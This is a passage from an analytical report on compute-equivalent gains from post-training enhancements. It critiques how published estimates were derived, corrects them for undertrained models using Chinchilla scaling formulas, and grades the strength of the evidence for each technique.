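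The CEG can be very large when baseline scores stay flat over a wide range of training compute. In Epoch AI's data for GPQA Diamond, scores stay near guessing up to about 1e24 FLOP and then rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose guessing gives 25% and an enhancement raises a model to 37%. A model without the enhancement would need about 1e25 FLOP to match it. The CEG is therefore 10 if the enhanced model took 1e24 FLOP to train, 100 if it took 1e23 and 1,000 if it took 1e22. The enhancement adds 12 points in all three cases, and the CEG differs only because the smaller models start further back on the flat part of the curve.

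When larger plain models score lower than smaller ones, b is negative and the formula gives meaningless results. With b = −2, an 8-point gain has a CEG of 0.0001, and an 8-point loss has a CEG of 10,000. The CEG of 0.05 for step-by-step prompting on the algebra test AQuA arose this way.

### How the gain changes with model size

Step-by-step prompting and Toolformer's tools help larger models more, but agent scaffolds mostly help stronger models less. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected results on software repair tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score varied by 20 points depending on the scaffold (33.6% to 53.6%), while scores for the stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 varied by 4.4 points (73.2% to 77.6%). The comparison is rough because it treats the two Opus models as one and covers fewer scaffolds for them.

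*Beyond the Model* (2026) compared OpenCode, a scaffold with many features, with a minimal scaffold on several DeepSeek models. OpenCode barely improved the score of DeepSeek-R1, helped DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1 more, and made almost no difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (34.3 against 33.7). The proposed explanation is that a weak model can't make use of a complex scaffold and a strong one doesn't need it, so the benefit is greatest in between. An estimate made at one model size can therefore be too high or too low at another.

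When the gain changes with size, the compute a plain model would need to match the enhanced one differs from the compute a developer saves, as the first section showed. Davidson and colleagues use the first number but consider the second an equally valid definition. Suppose an enhancement adds Δ points at the size where the developer applies it, and enhanced models gain b′ points per tenfold compute. Then

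compute needed to match = 10^(Δ/b)

compute saved = 10^(Δ/b′)

We find the compute needed by moving up the plain curve until the score has risen by Δ points, and the compute saved by moving down the enhanced curve until the score has fallen by Δ points.

If an enhancement adds 8 points to a model's score and plain models gain 10 points per tenfold increase in training compute, a plain model needs about 6.3 times the compute to match the enhanced one. The compute saved by training a smaller model and enhancing it to match the original plain model can be different. If the enhancement helps large models more, so that enhanced models gain 16 points per tenfold increase, the saving is only about 3.2 times. If it helps small models more, so that enhanced models gain 5 points per tenfold increase, the saving is about 40 times. The compute needed is the more useful figure for a developer who wants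 to know what an existing model is now worth, while the compute saved is more useful for planning a smaller training run.

Gundlach and colleagues avoid the ambiguity between compute saved and compute needed by defining a function f(C), where a plain model trained with compute C performs as well as an enhanced one trained with C / f(C). The factor of compute saved is f at the enhanced model's own compute. The factor of extra compute a plain model needs to match the enhanced one is f at that plain model's larger compute. For the Transformer's gain over the older LSTM design, f reached about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

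Extrapolating such a function is risky. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining methods had become 3,360 times more efficient than the LSTM at 2023 compute levels, but changing the difference in steepness between the LSTM and Transformer curves by a quarter gave estimates from 485 to 35,860. Extrapolation would also be risky for a post-training enhancement whose gain grows with scale. Davidson and colleagues' estimates come from models of very different sizes, so comparing two techniques in their list partly compares model sizes.

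### Points, compute or cost per solved task

Points gained are the better measure for comparing techniques on one test with one model. They don't depend on the slope, so they remain usable when plain scores are flat or falling. But a point doesn't represent the same improvement at every score level. When Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 85% to 98% on the actuarial questions, it gained 13 points but made nearly nine tenths fewer errors.

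The CEG is useful for deciding whether an enhancement can replace a larger training run. It is reliable only where unenhanced models' scores rise steadily with training compute and the enhanced score falls within the range those models reached. Readers also need to know how many points the enhancement added and how steeply scores rise with compute.

Researchers can compare gains across tests without converting them to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, estimates a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and one capability value for each model. A test on which all models improve slowly gets a low slope, so it doesn't inflate the gain. But a single value per model would hide differences between tasks, so it would poorly describe the effect of a calculator, which helps mainly with arithmetic.

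Compute per solved task is more informative than success rate when systems score about the same but use very different amounts of compute, as agents often do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the task. Yet Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40 between scaffolds, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

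An average score can also hide changes that matter to users. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a different scaffold can change which tasks a system solves without raising its overall score.

For reasoning modes, the number of tokens used per correct answer also varies between tests. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports scores and token counts for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with and without thinking. The last column is tokens per question divided by the share of correct answers.

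| Test | Score without thinking | Score with thinking | Increase in tokens per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.7 | 85.7 | 8.0× |
| MATH, 500 problems | 68.6 | 83.8 | 3.2× |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 1.4× |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.2 | 24.8 | 7.6× |

Thinking added about 13 points on both GSM8K and AIME, but tokens per correct answer rose eightfold on GSM8K and only 1.4-fold on AIME. The AIME gain amounts to only four more problems solved. On GPQA Diamond, thinking only raised the model's score to the level of guessing, so the extra tokens may not have helped at all.

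The average cost of a right answer can still understate the cost of each additional one. On the actuarial questions, Claude Opus 4.6 cost 4.7 times as much per question with its reasoning mode as without it. The average cost per right answer rose about fourfold, but each additional right answer cost about 24 times as much as one without reasoning. That could be worth paying if mistakes are expensive, but may not be if someone will check every answer anyway.

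## How far can the published estimates be trusted?

The published compute-equivalent gains are better evidence that a technique helps on a particular test than of how much training compute that help is worth. Most come from the 2023 review, whose method tends to produce high values. Several of its comparisons also used large models trained on too little text, and a rough correction for this lowers some of those figures by a quarter to two thirds. Only one estimate, for retrieval, rests on strong evidence.

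### How the review picked its numbers

Davidson and colleagues took one paper for each technique and normally kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark, which inflates the result when the estimates are noisy. If six pairs all had a true CEG of 5, and random error typically moved each estimate up or down by a factor of two, the highest of the six would usually be around 12. Many papers offered fewer than six usable pairs, so the real inflation is probably smaller. Davidson and colleagues also had rules that lower the estimates or make them more reliable. They discarded pairs in which a model combined several enhancements, and they left out benchmarks where a language model marks the answers.

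The inventors of a technique choose which benchmarks to report, and Davidson and colleagues expect them to favour tests on which it does well. They also expect inventors to include a larger model without the technique more often when the comparison is flattering. A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) usually cannot be calculated without that larger model, so the review may have missed unflattering comparisons.

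The review's figures fit this suspicion. It estimated gains for 13 techniques, not counting the combination of Minerva with majority voting. Six have estimates on three or more benchmarks, and for five of those (Toolformer, Retro, solved examples, step-by-step prompting and InstructGPT) the lowest estimate is 2 or less. The lowest for the sixth, Minerva, is 5. The other seven techniques have estimates on only one or two benchmarks, and all of those estimates are above 5. Some of these techniques are narrow by design. For example, nobody would expect a verifier for mathematics to help with translation. But the pattern suggests that a uniformly high CEG often means that nobody looked for a test where the technique fails.

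The review's main finding, that most enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, therefore applies to techniques measured on tests that suit them. Its summary table lists a CEG above 9 "on many benchmarks" for step-by-step prompting. The lower estimates, from 1.2 to 2, appear only in an appendix.

The review also contains some slips. It reports that AlphaCode's larger model took five times the compute of the smaller one, then gives the CEG as above 6, though the footnote's arithmetic supports 6. Its discussion gives Minerva with majority voting a CEG of 30 on science benchmarks, but its results table lists 6 and 12. These slips don't change the overall picture, but they are a reason not to rely on any single figure.

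### Bounds that stop at the largest model

There is also a bias toward underestimating the gains. Ten of the 14 entries with an estimate in the review's summary table begin with "more than", and many of these are capped by the largest unenhanced model available for comparison, even if the true gain is larger.

Some estimates are only lower bounds, which happens when a small enhanced model outscores the largest plain model available. This doesn't reliably cancel the upward biases, because the two mostly affect different tests. A small enhanced model is most likely to beat the largest plain one on tests like TruthfulQA, where plain models' scores barely rise with size. The bound there is calculated correctly but shows little about the technique. Where scores rise steadily with compute, the estimates tend to be modest and to fall within the range of available models, as with Minerva's 5x on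 science exams.

The figure of "more than 2,000" for Minerva with majority voting on hard mathematics isn't a bound of this kind. It was rounded down from two estimates, 2,400 and 1,200,000, both of which come from extending a fitted line far beyond the data.

### Correcting for models trained on too little text

Several of the large models behind the review's figures were not compute-optimal. PaLM 540B trained on about 1.4 tokens per parameter and the largest GPT-3 on about 1.7, while the usual recommendation is about 20.

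The recommendation to train smaller models on more tokens comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tests. PaLM 540B was also trained on fewer tokens than the paper recommends for its size, so a small enhanced model that beats it shows a smaller gain than the ratio of their training compute implies.

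The review's authors acknowledge this but don't adjust their figures. We can estimate the size of the effect with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their models:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on too few tokens. The constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849.

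PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B were both trained on 780 billion tokens, so the formula gives them the same token penalty, 0.168. The parameter penalty is 0.089 for the smaller model and 0.043 for the larger, so their predicted losses are 0.257 and 0.211 above the floor.

The next step is to ask how much compute a well-balanced training run would need to reach each of those losses. In the best split, the two penalties keep a fixed proportion to each other, with αA/N^α equal to βB/D^β. Both N and D can then be written in terms of R, the loss above the floor, and since compute is about 6ND,

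C ∝ R^−(1/α + 1/β)

With these constants, the exponent is about 6.46. Going from 62 to 540 billion parameters is therefore equivalent to scaling up the compute of a well-balanced run by (0.257 / 0.211)^6.46 ≈ 3.6 times, although Google used nearly nine times as much compute for the larger model as for the smaller one.

The table repeats the calculation for other pairs of plain models that the review used. The last column uses a later re-fit of the same formula.

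| Plain models | Ratio of compute used | Well-balanced equivalent, original constants | Well-balanced equivalent, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 62B to 540B | 9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| PaLM, 8B to 540B | 67 | 25 | 49 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B to 175B | 26 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT-3, 1.3B to 175B | 135 | 73 | 134 |
| Retro's plain models, 132M to 1.3B | 10 | 34 | 36 |

The re-fit comes from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again, and the new constants matched the data much better. The software that fitted the original constants had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone overstates the token penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. With the rounded constants, the PaLM step in the first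 row would be worth 3.2 and the GPT-3 step from 6.7B would be worth 8.9.

The re-fitted column is probably the better guide. It implies an ideal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods and with how they trained Chinchilla. The original constants imply about 70, which exaggerates the harm from training on too few tokens.

On these numbers, the techniques still look valuable, but less so than in the published estimates. The CEG of 9 for step-by-step prompting on word problems falls to 3.6 with the original constants or 5.1 with the re-fitted ones, so it no longer clearly exceeds the review's headline figure of 5. The verifier's bound of 26 falls to between 11 and 17, and Minerva's 67 on competition mathematics falls to between 25 and 49.

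The correction can also raise an estimate. Retro's smallest plain model trained on over 3,000 tokens per parameter, far more than was efficient, so a balanced run could have matched it with much less compute. The step up from it is therefore worth more than the ratio of 10 suggests. For InstructGPT, the effects of overtraining the 1.3B model and undertraining the 175B model nearly cancel out in the re-fitted version.

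These values are rough. The largest models used to fit the formula had 16 billion parameters, so applying it to a model with 540 billion is a long extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the same formula by fitting it to small runs and predicting larger ones, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. The calculation also assumes that models with equal loss get equal benchmark scores, and that a formula fitted to one company's training text holds for Google's and OpenAI's.

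### Small tests and leaked questions

Errors in a benchmark score become much larger errors in the CEG, because the CEG grows exponentially with the points gained. Suppose a technique raises a score by 8 points on a 500-question test, and a tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The CEG is then about 6. If both models score near 50%, the 8-point gain has a margin of error of about 6 points from chance alone, so the CEG could be anywhere from 1.5 to 26. With 5,000 questions, the range narrows to between 4 and 10. Comparing the two models question by question would narrow it further, but few of the studies behind the CEG figures do this. Several of the tests also have far fewer than 500 questions, including the 272 undergraduate problems used for Minerva and the 100 HotpotQA questions used for LATS.

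Results from a single training run can also be due to chance. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tested a technique that runs some of a model's layers a second time, and compared each looped model with one of equal size that had received the same fine-tuning. In the smallest model, looping raised the score from 44.2% to 48.3%, and the looped version scored higher with all four random starting points. That result alone would have looked like a clear success, but none of three training recipes produced a significant gain in the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

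Part of that success also came from the token limit, because the looped model finished its answer within the limit more often than its twin did. The looped model was still more accurate on the GSM8K problems that both models finished. Even so, the result shows that a token limit can produce part of a gain.

Leaked test questions can make a CEG too high or too low. If the fine-tuning data contain some of the answers, the enhanced model's score is too high. In the invented example, a leak worth 5 points would raise the gain from 8 points to 13 and the CEG from 6 to 20. If the pretraining data contain the answers, larger plain models may memorise more of them than smaller ones, which would make scores rise faster with compute. If scores rose by 13 points instead of 10 for each tenfold increase in compute, the CEG would fall to about 4.

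The review doesn't list leakage among its limitations, and only some of the papers it used, including those on Minerva and Retro, checked for it.

### Compute that nobody has published

Davidson and colleagues count two estimates, Toolformer and Orca, that compare models from different families. LATS arguably belongs with them, because OpenAI hasn't published how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in design or data.

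OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The review assumes that GPT-4 took ten times as much as GPT-3.5, and an error in this ratio matters most where the estimate extrapolates. The CEG of about 400 for LATS on HotpotQA is this ratio, 10, raised to the power 2.6 (39/15). If the ratio were 5, the CEG would be about 66, and if it were 20, about 2,400.

One guess also feeds another. To work out what step-level judging cost, the review needed the number of tokens GPT-4 trained on. It took its rough figure for GPT-4's compute, 2e25 FLOP, and applied a rule of thumb for well-balanced models:

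tokens ≈ 2 × √FLOP

This gives about 9 trillion tokens, which the review rounds to 10 trillion.

For most reasoning models, outsiders also have to guess which model the developer started from. DeepSeek's R1 is the main exception, so the 11-fold gain worked out earlier from its GPQA Diamond scores is a useful check on Epoch AI's estimate of about 10-fold. However, that calculation relies on a slope taken from other companies' models.

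### How the figures travelled

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of general-purpose AI, brought the review's result to policymakers. It describes 16 methods that generally took less than 1% of pretraining compute and improved capabilities "approximately" as much as 5 times more pretraining resources would.

Each part of that summary is imprecise. The review's summary table has 16 rows, but one is a combination of two techniques, and two others, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel, have no estimated gain. The review reported that most techniques were worth more than 5 times the compute, so "approximately 5" understates the finding by turning a lower limit into a central value. The report also overstates the finding by referring to the systems' capabilities in general, when the review measured scores on particular benchmarks. The "less than 1%" is also out of date, given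 how much compute some developers now spend on reinforcement learning.

The next edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that several developers have widely adopted inference-time scaling, which uses more compute for each answer. Its summary of developments since January 2025 gives no compute multiple for that change. Heise's news article about the new edition, *AI Safety Report 2026*, says that improvements in AI increasingly come from post-training. Both developments make the 2023 figure less useful as a summary of current practice, because the review covered no reasoning models.

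Eli and Joel, who worked with SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, extended the review's list to forecast how quickly post-training enhancements improve. Their rates were very rough, and they concluded that the existing data are insufficient. They gave priority to new experiments that measure how well enhancements combine and how they perform directly on tests of dangerous capabilities, without converting the results into compute.

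*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, raises a more basic objection: it lists human-feedback training, long reasoning and tools among changes that can't really be quantified as efficiency. That is right for a web browser, which no amount of pretraining can replace. It seems too strong for mathematics, where larger models without these enhancements do get steadily better, so converting an enhancement's benefit into training compute at least makes sense.

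The essay's warning about double-counting also applies to post-training. In its example, a company buys more chips, loses some efficiency, then recovers it with better software. Counting the recovery as algorithmic progress and multiplying it by the growth in compute counts the same chips twice. A forecast that multiplies growth in compute, gains from better pretraining data and a CEG for post-training could double-count in a similar way. Training on a larger model's answers, for instance, can count as both a data improvement and a post-training enhancement.

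### What a reliable measurement needs

Controlled experiments on pretraining show how to get more reliable estimates. In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab describes one his team ran on a smaller version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They added known improvements to the model, kept the training data fixed, and measured how much compute it took to reach the same loss. Three improvements together gave a CEG of about 3.5. A fourth, a memory-saving design called multi-query attention, gave no gain in training.

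This avoids several of the review's problems, since every comparison uses the same model family, data and measure. But Josephson's team used one small model and measured only pretraining loss, and they note that post-training techniques may behave differently. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that FlashAttention, one of the team's three improvements, saves time without reducing the number of operations. The 3.5 must therefore be based at least partly on chip time, so it isn't directly comparable to a CEG in FLOP.

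Gundlach and colleagues went further by testing changes both separately and together, and by tuning the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) for every model family. Tuning matters because a badly tuned baseline makes any new method look good. They also found that whether there seems to be any progress can depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain about 63% in efficiency each year when measured against the older LSTM design, but nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

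For a post-training enhancement, a sound experiment would look roughly like this:

1. Train one family of plain models with the same data and a sensible balance of size and tokens. Five models, each with about three times the compute of the last, would cover a hundredfold range.
2. Choose the benchmarks, prompts and scoring before seeing any results. Include some tests on which the technique should not help, and use questions written after the training data were collected.
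3. Apply the enhancement at three or more sizes, and put as much effort into prompting and tuning the plain models.
4. Give both versions the same inference compute, or report the gain at several levels of it.
5. Repeat the fine-tuning with different random starting points, and publish the points gained and the slope of the plain curve alongside the CEG.
6. Test the enhancement alone and together with others.

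Davidson and colleagues recommend the core of this design, which is a single model family, compute-optimal training and benchmarks specified in advance. Training all five models without enhancements takes only about one and a half times the compute of the largest, and the resulting curve of performance against compute can be reused for every enhancement tested. Reaching a useful scale is harder, since reasoning and agent techniques may do little for models that a university can afford to train.

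Comparing methods at equal inference compute can change which one looks better. *Thomson* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, as released, with a version given further post-training. Combining four answers per question raised the released model's average score by 6.1 points, to 71.2. The post-trained model scored 71.9 with a single answer, at about a quarter of the running cost.

In the same experiment, post-training alone added 6.8 points and combining answers alone added 6.1, but together they added only 8.8, less than the sum of 12.9. The two methods presumably correct many of the same errors, though a higher starting score also leaves less room to improve. Multiplying their separate CEGs would have overstated their combined effect, which is why the last step in the list matters.

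### Grading the evidence

The grades below rate the evidence for the size of each compute-equivalent gain, not for whether the technique works. Instruction tuning, for example, clearly makes models more useful, but attempts to express that gain in training compute are poor. Strong evidence compares models of several sizes within one family, uses published compute figures, and holds up when checked. Moderate evidence has one or two serious weaknesses that could change the estimate several-fold. Weak evidence relies on guessed compute, compares models from different families, or uses a test on which models without the enhancement hardly improve with size.

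| Enhancement | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, for predicting web text | Strong | Same design, data and token count across a wide range of sizes, and the gain remains on text that doesn't overlap with the database. The correction for training balance would raise it. |
| Step-by-step prompting | Moderate | Two families and over a hundred later papers agree that it helps mainly on mathematics and logic. The PaLM figures are too high, and many newer models do it unprompted. |
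| Solved examples in the prompt | Moderate | Eight sizes of one family, but the bound on language understanding depends on how one subtest is scored. |
| Verifiers and choosing among answers | Moderate | One family with published sizes for the main result. It covers one mathematics test on which larger models improve slowly, and recent figures borrow their slopes. |
| Step-level verifiers | Weak | Two systems define the whole curve, and a far larger model supplied the training labels. |
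| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Moderate | Estimates centre on about 10, and DeepSeek's published figures agree. For OpenAI and Anthropic, both the compute and the starting models are guesses. |
| Further training on scientific text | Moderate | One family, a large test and a check for memorised answers support the bound on competition mathematics. The fitted values of 1,700 and 1,200,000 are weak. |
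| Self-written programming puzzles | Moderate | One family trained on the same text, but a single benchmark, a hundred attempts per problem and a baseline without training for code. |
| Instruction tuning | Weak | The large figures come from human preference or from tests where GPT-3 barely improved with size. Standard tests give gains near 1. |
| Calculators, code and web search | Weak | Comparisons cross families or use tests on which plain models don't improve. The best evidence for code has no larger plain model to convert it. |
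| Agent scaffolds | Weak | The compute of both models is a guess, and on one test the agent learned whether its answer was right. |
| Learning from a larger model's answers | Weak | Different families, guessed compute, and no account of the teacher's own training. |
| Small sets of reasoning examples | Weak | Large gains in points, but only one model size, a borrowed slope and two groups that measured the same starting model differently. |

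The evidence on reinforcement learning for reasoning was the hardest to grade. The individual estimates run from 1 to 100, a spread that would normally mean a weak grade, but the grade is higher because the DeepSeek estimate doesn't require guessing the base model or its compute. If a second developer published the same details, with scores for several of its own plain models, that would help settle the figure more than any further analysis of OpenAI's models.
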